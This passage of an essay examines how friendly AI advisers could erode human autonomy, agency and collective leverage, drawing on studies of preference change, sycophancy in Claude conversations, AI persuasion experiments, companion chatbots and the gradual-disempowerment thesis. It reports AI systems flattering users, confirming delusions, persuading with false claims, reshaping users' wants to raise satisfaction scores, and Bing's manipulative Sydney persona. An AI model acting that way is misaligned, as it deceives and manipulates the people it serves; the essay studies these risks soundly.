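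Those are sensible questions, but an AI that answers them itself can use the answers to override almost anyone. It could conclude that the baker's loan comes from guilt towards her brother rather than from her considered values. If it predicts that she will thank it later, it can describe blocking the loan as respect for her autonomy. The original argument then applies to autonomy too, because the system is maximising autonomy as it understands it, and people sometimes choose against their autonomy. A system designed to preserve her future freedom might even discourage her from joining a strict religious order, even if she had thought about it for years.

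Making people choose more often is not a reliable solution either. Sunstein (2017) observes in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often do not want to choose, and that requiring them to choose overrides their wishes. If the baker has told her adviser to handle the insurance, asking her about every policy would not increase her autonomy.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what the system should pursue. They contrast consented guidance, in which a person authorises the system to help her live up to her own longer-term goals, with technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those goals. The baker could ask her adviser to delay any loan to relatives by a week, much as the gambler asked the casinos to bar him. This is an improvement because she chose the restriction herself. But someone still has to decide what happens if she changes her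 mind during that week and wants the money sent immediately.

Medicine offers a partial answer. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if her doctor thinks the refusal is foolish, and a foolish decision alone does not prove her incompetent. A court can decide if her competence is in serious doubt. An AI could follow a similar rule by treating an adult's clear refusal as final in matters that mainly affect her, and leaving doubts about her competence to people outside the system. It could still warn her, and it would not have to help her harm others. This rule would sometimes make people worse off, because the system would have to let them make mistakes it had correctly foreseen. For example, the baker's 30,000 would go to her brother, and she might never get it back.

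## Influence: how advice and companionship change what people believe and want

An adviser that never blocks a choice may still shape what a person wants. The baker might lend her brother the 30,000 partly because of how her adviser has talked about family and money for fifteen years. The blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagined an extreme case of this influence in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a short story that became known as "The Whispering Earring".

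The earring whispers advice to its wearer. Its first advice is always to take it off, which it never repeats if she ignores it. It then tells her what would make her happiest, and this is always better than what she would have come up with alone. It starts with major decisions, moves on to bedtimes and breakfast, and finally directs individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks that she obeys by reflex. An old book records 274 wearers. Everyone who disobeyed the advice regretted it, while nobody regretted following it, and most wearers ended up rich and much loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, which does most of the brain's deliberate thinking, had wasted away.

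The earring has no aims of its own, so it is friendly in the user-serving sense. With its help, the wearer has more power than ever, but her guaranteed power falls to almost nothing because she could not plan even a breakfast without it. She also loses her agency, because by the end she only carries out the earring's choices.

It is harder to say whether she loses her autonomy. The earring pursues whatever goals she has at the moment, so in a sense she still acts on her own values. But people also revise their values, often by thinking about them, failing at something or arguing with a friend. A wearer who has stopped thinking cannot discover that she wanted the wrong thing. The satisfaction of the 274 wearers is weak evidence in the earring's favour, because they had lost much of what a person needs to feel regret.

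One early reader asked why it should matter who is living the successful life. Scott replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat her brain, absorb her goals and then live roughly her life, only better. Another reader thought the atrophied brain made the earring too obviously sinister, and proposed "Consequence Glasses" instead. These make good choices look attractive, so salad tastes wonderful and a swindler looks like one. The wearer sets their strength with a knob and makes every choice herself. The reader worried that the only way to judge the glasses might be to put them on and look in a mirror.

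*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* disputes what it describes as the story's usual moral, that people should not hand their agency to something that only seems benevolent. Some people now apply that moral to AI assistants. The glasses are closer than the earring to an AI adviser's influence, because they change what appeals to the wearer but let her choose.

### Systems that can succeed by changing the person

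Preference change is a lasting change in what someone wants or values, which is different from learning how to get what they already want. The baker learns a fact when the adviser shows her that rye bread would sell better. Her preferences change if she reads the adviser's weekly profit summaries for years and comes to care more about profit than about bread.

Influence complicates alignment because a system rewarded for a user's satisfaction can succeed by changing what she wants instead of meeting the wants she already has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises it more than nagging her does. Alice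 ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

Their simplest mathematical case involves Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, rates each later one at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0, while two exposures total 0, three total 100 and ten total 800. A system whose only goal is to maximize the sum of these ratings will therefore convert him if it plans for at least three interactions.

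Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If she would give higher ratings on average in the second state, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by moving her there. Similarly, Oberman's adviser gains from fostering reliance once it gives the future enough weight. Making the system short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which attracts attention now but reduces trust later, while one that looks further ahead may not.

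The alternative is to decide whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgment the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It may pay to make her easier to please |
| The person at the end | It may pay even more, because her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | She may be unable to outgrow her old wishes |
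| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her become wiser than that |
| Every person she could become, all of whom must prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Often the AI may do nothing |

The third answer can also fail, though it looks safest because a system that serves only her original wishes seems to have no reason to change her. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's wishes as he first states them could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought he would otherwise have come to question. In another example, Derek has always wanted to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to write, and it keeps pushing after he finds that he hates writing.

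Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. That seems fair, though an AI system can be trained to adjust every sentence to raise a score, which friends don't usually do.

### Wei Dai's worry about aligned AI

In Alice's case the problem is the score, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued in 2018 that even aligned AI could corrupt human values without anyone intending harm. He noted that machine-learning systems tend to fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and that a tiny change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Human values also formed under limited conditions, and Dai saw no reason to expect them to be more robust.

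He described several ways well-meant help could push people outside those conditions. AI could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could keep up. It could invent pastimes that some part of the mind cannot resist. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at their own request.

This last problem could arise without any intent to mislead, because an AI that searches hard for the argument a person will find most convincing tends to find one whose flaws she doesn't notice. Suppose that one in a hundred of the arguments an AI could offer is unsound but more convincing than any sound one. If the AI picks an argument at random, it will pick an unsound one 1 per cent of the time. If it drafts 500 and picks the one its user would find most convincing, it will pick an unsound one more than 99 per cent of the time.

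A person's values can fail by her own standards if she would give them up once she understood how she came to hold them. This is a reply to the objection that values cannot be wrong because they are themselves the standard.

Other AI safety researchers thought Dai's analogy was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions misfire. This ability has served people well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can go wrong together, as they do in cults, and that safeguards that work against human persuaders might fail against a much stronger one. Nobody can yet test that claim on a superintelligence, but present-day systems offer some evidence about a milder version of it.

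### Sycophancy, and a study of 1.5 million conversations

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers can cause it unintentionally through a common training method. They ask people to rate answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly. Because people like agreement, the assistant can learn to agree with them. The man who borrowed against his house after months of praise for his business plan was using a sycophantic chatbot.

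In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this and related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her without her noticing into ranking jobs above wildlife, or misstate her position in a public comment it writes for her.

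This is close to a loss of autonomy. The definition deliberately leaves out much of what dependence involves. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but Sharma and colleagues do not count her as disempowered. They also don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these results. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the potential in the rest from none to severe, and a further step grouped and summarised these conversations so that researchers did not have to read private messages.

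Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases of the other two kinds, in which people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily.

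Rates of moderate or severe potential depended heavily on the topic. They were about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent each for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of use. In the conversations about distorted beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, and the AI rarely invented claims outright. Users typically brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues were spying on them, the AI emphatically confirmed it, and they built on it. Other people asked the AI to write romantic messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

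The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that did not seem their own. Some had sent a message the AI drafted and regretted it at once, a reaction summed up by the phrase "it wasn't me".

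To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or users with ordinary technical complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the models improved.

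Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where people showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often included regret. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore get a warning about messages people regretted sending, but not about the false beliefs.

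The effect on training may be milder than this suggests. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that take over someone's judgment. They generated up to 32 replies to each and selected among them with one of Anthropic's models for predicting human preferences. Selecting from more replies did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the preference model neither strongly favored them nor filtered them out.

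### What transcripts cannot show

A study of single conversations cannot follow anyone over time, so it would miss the slow changes that matter most in the baker's case. It also doesn't compare Claude's advice with what people would have heard elsewhere. Those who asked Claude whether their partners were abusive might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as sure and no better informed. Some may have been right about their partners and better off for leaving. Because people seldom come back to tell a chatbot that its advice ruined a friendship, the counts of actual harm are probably too low.

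Grading errors could have the opposite effect and inflate the reported rates. The AI grader came within one level of human graders more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test when there are only four levels. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe case of distorted belief, these mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported 0.076 per cent. The difference between personal and technical topics is more reliable than the exact rates because it is so large.

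### How well AI persuades

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The median chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

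| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

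The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. People's views shifted more in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up.

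In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again after five to ten months. In that group, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A new request for donations about four and a half months later showed no lasting effect from either.

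The AI systems in these trials were instructed to persuade, as a friendly adviser normally would not be, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. The trials do show that people's own judgment gives them little protection against a fluent stream of claims, some of them false, and an adviser can produce such a stream by accident. The effects faded, which suggests that one conversation does not permanently change anyone's values. But the baker talks to her adviser every week for twenty years, and no trial has measured the effect of repeated persuasion of that kind.

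### Companionship and emotional dependence

Researchers know less about AI companions. In the largest detailed trial, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one kind of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

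Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone used it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which compare kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation rather than using a chatbot with not using one.

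In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for where they had started. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but it doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may talk to a chatbot more because she is becoming lonelier.

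The randomised comparisons gave small and mixed results. After adjusting for time spent, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. The expressive voice had no clear effect on how much people socialised. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. If a more engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, adjusting for time spent will hide some of that harm.

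Most participants had never used a companion app, and they averaged about five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who consider a chatbot their closest friend. Sharma and colleagues found such people in their transcripts. Some had written files to preserve an AI partner's personality from one conversation to the next, and some were distressed about message limits.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on long-term use in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They report that AI companions can improve wellbeing and reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social life, but that heavy emotional reliance carries risks of dependence and withdrawal. A companion that rarely gets angry and never needs anything in return may also make human friends seem like hard work. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that developers rely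 too much on immediate ratings, which measure the comfort users feel at the time but not the later effects. Much of the research they cite is only suggestive, however. Pi and colleagues warn that surveys and ordinary trials are poorly suited to studying relationships that change over time, and recommend following people for longer and observing them in daily life.

### Teachers, friends and books

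A defender of AI advisers could say that this kind of influence is not new. A good teacher changes what her pupils care about, and people choose friends partly because they like who they become around them. A person whom nobody had influenced would have hardly any values. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this, since therapy chatbots and AI tutors are meant to influence people. They also show that the mathematics of Bob's case would fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where he learns to love opera instead of becoming a conspiracy theorist.

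So influence can't be wrong merely because it changes someone. Human and AI influence do differ in degree, though. A teacher has thirty pupils and limited hours, and she cannot test a thousand phrasings to see which one sways a particular child. Pupils also have many teachers, who disagree, whereas millions of people may consult the same model, with effects on a whole culture. A friend has moods and needs of her own, which can be tiresome but teach people something about how others see them. But human influence also includes cults and advertising, and an honest AI could well be a better influence than either.

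People usually judge influence by how it works. One test is openness, or whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Flattery often fails this test, because praise loses its force once someone knows that the speaker praises everybody. But telling people that they are talking to a machine is not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

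A second test is whether the influence works through relevant reasons and would weaken if those reasons proved false. A novel can pass without making arguments if it truthfully shows what a certain kind of life is like. The persuasion trials are troubling by this standard because false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI offered reasons, but the listeners could not tell which were good. To pass, an adviser would have to check its own claims and perhaps say less, which would make it somewhat less persuasive.

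The third test is whether the person later endorses the influence, and it is the most tempting because it lets the person judge. It fails when the influence also produces the endorsement. Alice approves of her diet, Bob is glad that someone showed him what he now sees as the truth, and most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The test can also wrongly count good influence as bad, since a man whose friends talked him out of a cult may resent them for years.

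Suppose a person would endorse a good change 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent of the time, because she adapts to either. If good and bad changes were equally likely beforehand, her endorsement raises the probability that the change was good from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

Requiring consent both before and after the change would rule out Alice's case, but also much of education, since few ten-year-olds agree in advance to learn to enjoy algebra. An adult's endorsement of a change means more if they know how it came about, have spent some time away from the influence, and could realistically have said no.

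At fifty-five, the baker says she is glad that she now cares more about profit than about bread. If she would have been just as glad after twenty years with an adviser that praised her craftsmanship, her answer is weak evidence of which adviser was better for her. She might learn more by spending a summer without the weekly summaries, or by talking to an old friend who remembers what she used to want.

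## Collective leverage: what happens when institutions no longer need people

The baker's town council mends the road outside her shop partly because she votes, and partly because shops like hers pay local taxes and employ people who live nearby. If automated firms come to pay nearly all the tax, she will still have her vote, and her adviser will be as helpful as ever. But she will have lost her leverage over the council, because it would lose little by leaving the road full of holes.

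Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper that gave this thesis its name, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way, without any AI seizing power. It makes six claims:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
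3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough in several systems at once, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to survive.

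Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar problem in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning is best at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force might get AI that reduces reported crime, and a company might get AI that raises satisfaction scores, while real safety and satisfaction fall behind and people slowly lose the ability to steer society. In Christiano's account, the problem starts with systems that pursue the wrong target, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each system did what its user asked.

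### Explicit and implicit control

People control institutions explicitly through deliberate acts such as elections, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly through side effects that nobody designed. The economy, for example, serves people largely because they are most of its workers and customers. A café sells the coffee its customers like because they have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

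People seem to have implicit control over an institution only if they can withhold what it needs. Slaveholders in the American South badly needed the people they enslaved, but those people had no lawful way to leave or bargain.

Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them. Retirees vote in large numbers, and younger workers expect to be old one day. So explicit control such as voting can protect people whom the economy does not need, at least while it needs their children. No modern country has had to support a whole population that nobody needs, so the claim about implicit control has not been tested directly.

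Votes would probably weaken too, because implicit control helps to enforce them. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might refuse to fire on their relatives. If the government needed none of these people, the result would depend on whether judges and officials upheld the law. In countries where they have done so for generations, this could be a strong protection, though still weaker than law and leverage together.

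### The economy

Firms adopt AI when it is cheaper or better than their staff, and their competitors then have to follow. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and provide safe conditions when they employ people, but not when they use software. Managers may then hand over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to AI, since a company that waits for a person to approve each one will be slower than its rivals.

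Workers now restrain firms by quitting, striking or refusing to join a disreputable industry. A cigarette company that struggled to recruit chemists could use AI instead. Customers restrain firms through what they buy, but most of them get their money from work, so replacing workers with AI could weaken both restraints at once.

AI could raise wages before it lowers them. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. As long as some essential tasks need people, cheap machines make those tasks more valuable. Once too few remain to occupy everyone, people have to compete with each other and with machines, and pay falls. A decade of rising wages would therefore be consistent with both this forecast and a much more optimistic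 one.

Markets also reward some things that harm people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. An instruction-following AI would plan such a campaign for any company that asked, and would probably do it well. A public-serving AI would decline, though the company might then find another supplier. The claim that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively is therefore convincing for instruction-following systems, but much less so if every capable system is public-serving.

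### The state

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to the people who supplied their money and armies. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in schooling and democracy followed about two generations later. The effect of schooling is hard to separate from the effects of growing wealth and foreign pressure.

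The need for police and soldiers may be the most important of these checks, because governments fall back on force when other kinds of control fail. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled police and troops to stop them, but these forces held back, and the government fell within weeks. An AI security system that followed instructions would have carried out an order to clear the streets, and AI surveillance might have found the organisers before anyone marched.

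Designers could build security systems that refuse brutal or unlawful orders. Citizens would then rely on the judgment of the system and of whoever trained it, instead of the consciences of thousands of officers. No dictator can change the minds of a whole army at once, but a single update could change the system's judgment everywhere.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI government could also benefit citizens through less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. An AI official does not take bribes or build a following of its own, which would appeal to both honest ministers and tyrants. The costs would be harder to see. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Laws could become so complicated that nobody could challenge one without an AI to explain it.

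### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat the parts of culture, such as beliefs, customs, stories and art, as competing to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good bread recipe does, and others because they exploit a weakness, as a chain letter does. So far the harm has been limited because an idea that ruins its believers loses the people who would pass it on. That limit could disappear if AI systems do much of the writing, recommending and reading, since an idea could keep spreading among them even if it ruined its human believers.

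Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a chatbot character called Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody, defensive and manipulative, and called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The researchers say the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

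People might also lose influence over the wider culture while their own culture thrives. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than earlier generations, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could become similarly marginal if AI systems made and chose most of what people read and watched.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls culture the most dangerous of the three domains because the loss itself keeps people from noticing it. People know when they cannot find work, but when their values shift, they want different things and may not see that as a loss. The baker had this difficulty when she tried to judge whether caring more about profit had been good for her. Taken strictly, though, the argument is hard to test, because both contentment and complaints could count as evidence of the loss.

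The evidence is mixed on Sahoo's further claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not become measurably less polarised. Three months may be too short to show a slow effect, and the people around them still had the ranked feed.

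### How a loss in one domain spreads

Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes automated firms and pays every citizen a generous income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the government for most of what they have, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Emerson's rule is that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it, so this change gives the government more power over its citizens and leaves them with less power over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people have protected their income by trusting the state to keep acting in their interest.

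Other remedies can fail in similar ways. If a government regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains more say over what they hear about the government. If a country gives voters more direct power, anyone who can sway voters gains power too. And firms that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that would slow them down.

Corrections can also spread through the same links. In many countries, doctors persuaded the public and voters persuaded governments, which led to tobacco advertising bans, higher tobacco taxes and a large fall in smoking. Kulveit and colleagues are right that economic power can corrupt politics, but that does not show that losses will spread faster than people can repair them. The smoking example also shows that repair can take decades, even when voters have plenty of influence.

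### Twice as rich, with a twelfth of the share

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, ordinary households receive 60, mostly as wages, and companies and a few large owners receive the rest. Thirty years later, household income has doubled to 120 units, mainly through public payments, but this is only 5 per cent of output. Total output is then 2,400 units, so the economy has grown by about 11 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary, but the economy must grow roughly this fast for people to become richer while their share falls this far.

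| | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,400 |
| Household income | 60 | 120 |
| Households' share of output | 60% | 5% |
| Demand lost if households spend a tenth less | 6% | 0.5% |
| Tax lost if half of households refuse to pay | 30% | 2.5% |
| Households' share of land | 60% | 5% |

The figures assume that everyone spends all their income, pays the same tax rate and spends the same fraction on land, which is in fixed supply. If the prices of cars and haircuts have not changed, households can buy twice as many as before. But a boycott or tax strike that would once have alarmed a government now hardly matters. Whether this is a loss depends on whether people value having a say in what their society does, as well as living comfortably in it.

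The last row shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. Total spending on land has grown 24-fold, and this has raised the price of land 24-fold, so people whose income has doubled can buy only a twelfth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run firms could outbid people in this way for land, energy and raw materials.

The sixth claim, that people might lose even the means to survive, is the least secure of the six because it requires the economy and the state to fail people at the same time, and to keep failing them long after the harm became obvious. Families who own their homes would not have to sell, and would become rich if they did. Energy supply can grow, even if land cannot. Governments could reserve farmland for food, as long as they still wanted to and could resist pressure from firms that wanted the land. People would go hungry only if this political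 protection also failed.

### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing workers. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the rents they earn from oil or minerals. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that once AI does the work, powerful people and institutions will have less reason to invest in everyone else.

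*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank counts both as high-income countries, and both provide citizens with free schooling and health care and employ many of them in government jobs. Some citizens are poor, and many foreign workers, who make up roughly four in ten residents, live in far worse conditions. Most Venezuelans did fall into poverty, but the worst of it came after the country's oil income had collapsed, so Venezuela is a bad example of a government too rich to need its people.

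The Gulf states, accurately described, support a milder conclusion. Saudi citizens cannot vote out their king, but most live comfortably. Their position resembles relative disempowerment, and it gives little reason to expect that a government with AI wealth would let its citizens starve. Foreign workers in the Gulf are a more worrying comparison, because they have few rights even though the economy needs them.

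Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it put much of the income into a public fund that is now worth several times the country's annual output. Norwegian voters can still dismiss their government. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But most Norwegian adults have jobs, and taxes and other income unrelated to oil pay for most of the budget, so Norway can't show what would happen if a government stopped needing its people.

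Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Others, including Michael Ross, find that oil has helped autocrats keep power, especially since the 1970s. Even on Ross's view, oil states need soldiers, police and clerks. A state that used AI for those jobs could depend on people less than any oil state has, so the comparison may understate the danger.

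### Whether power passes to owners or to machines

In the example with 2,400 units of output, 95 per cent does not go to households. A few hundred owners might direct that share, or nobody might direct it. Much of the debate about AI and inequality concerns a small group of people becoming very powerful. Kulveit and colleagues add that people in general, including the rich, might hand power to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

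One way to tell the difference is to imagine that the main owner of an automated company orders it to close a profitable division for reasons of her own. If the company obeys and survives, she has power. If obeying would let a rival take its customers within a year, she has much less, and competition largely determines what the company does. If she cannot tell what the division does without asking the company's AI, she has formal authority but little real authority, like the official who signs permits he cannot judge.

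Owners might gain power first and lose it later. A man who replaces ten thousand employees with AI no longer has to bargain with them, but after twenty years he may depend on his systems as much as the baker does on hers. Even if his systems are entirely loyal, he might still be choosing among plans they wrote.

The grade of friendliness affects who gains. Instruction-following AI favours owners and rulers because it gives them workers and guards who never refuse orders. Public-serving AI would give them less, but only by relying more on its own view of the public good. Competition law and taxes can reduce an owner's power, but they would do less about an economy of firms that nobody steers, even if people shared the profits widely.

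### Sharing profits and taking advice

People who lose their wages could live on profits. If ordinary households owned 30 per cent of the economy in the example, they would receive 720 units a year, twelve times their old income, and their share of output would fall only to 30 per cent. Ownership is much less equal than that today. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine tenths of the company shares that households own. If everyone else owned the remaining tenth of this future economy, they would receive 240 units, which is four times their old income but only 10 per cent of output.

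Wide ownership would therefore do much to prevent poverty and something to preserve people's influence, but it would not fully replace the leverage that comes from work. A company continually needs its workers' labour, which they can withhold, whereas its first shareholders cannot withhold money it has already spent. Small shareholders can vote, though they seldom control a board. They also need courts and a government to enforce their claim to the profits, so their position depends on a state that may no longer need them.

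Friendly advisers might help people notice the danger and act together. The baker's adviser could tell her that the council is losing its reasons to listen, find other shopkeepers with the same worry and draft a proposal. This could make a large difference, because ordinary people rarely have as much time or staff for politics as companies do.

However, good advice does not remove the pressure to automate. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 2 by replacing its staff, but each replacement also costs every firm 0.05, because the dismissed workers buy less. Automating leaves a firm 1.95 better off than not automating, whatever the others do, so an honest adviser that serves only that firm recommends it. If all 100 firms take the advice, each gains 2 but loses 5, ending up 3 worse off than if none had automated.

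The advisers could foresee this and propose an agreement that binds every firm. AI could make such agreements much cheaper to write and monitor, but someone would still have to punish firms that broke them. AI suppliers would lose sales under the agreement, and their own advisers might help them oppose it. Friendly advice is therefore most useful while the people who receive it still have votes that count or work they can withhold.

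### How far institutions have stopped needing people

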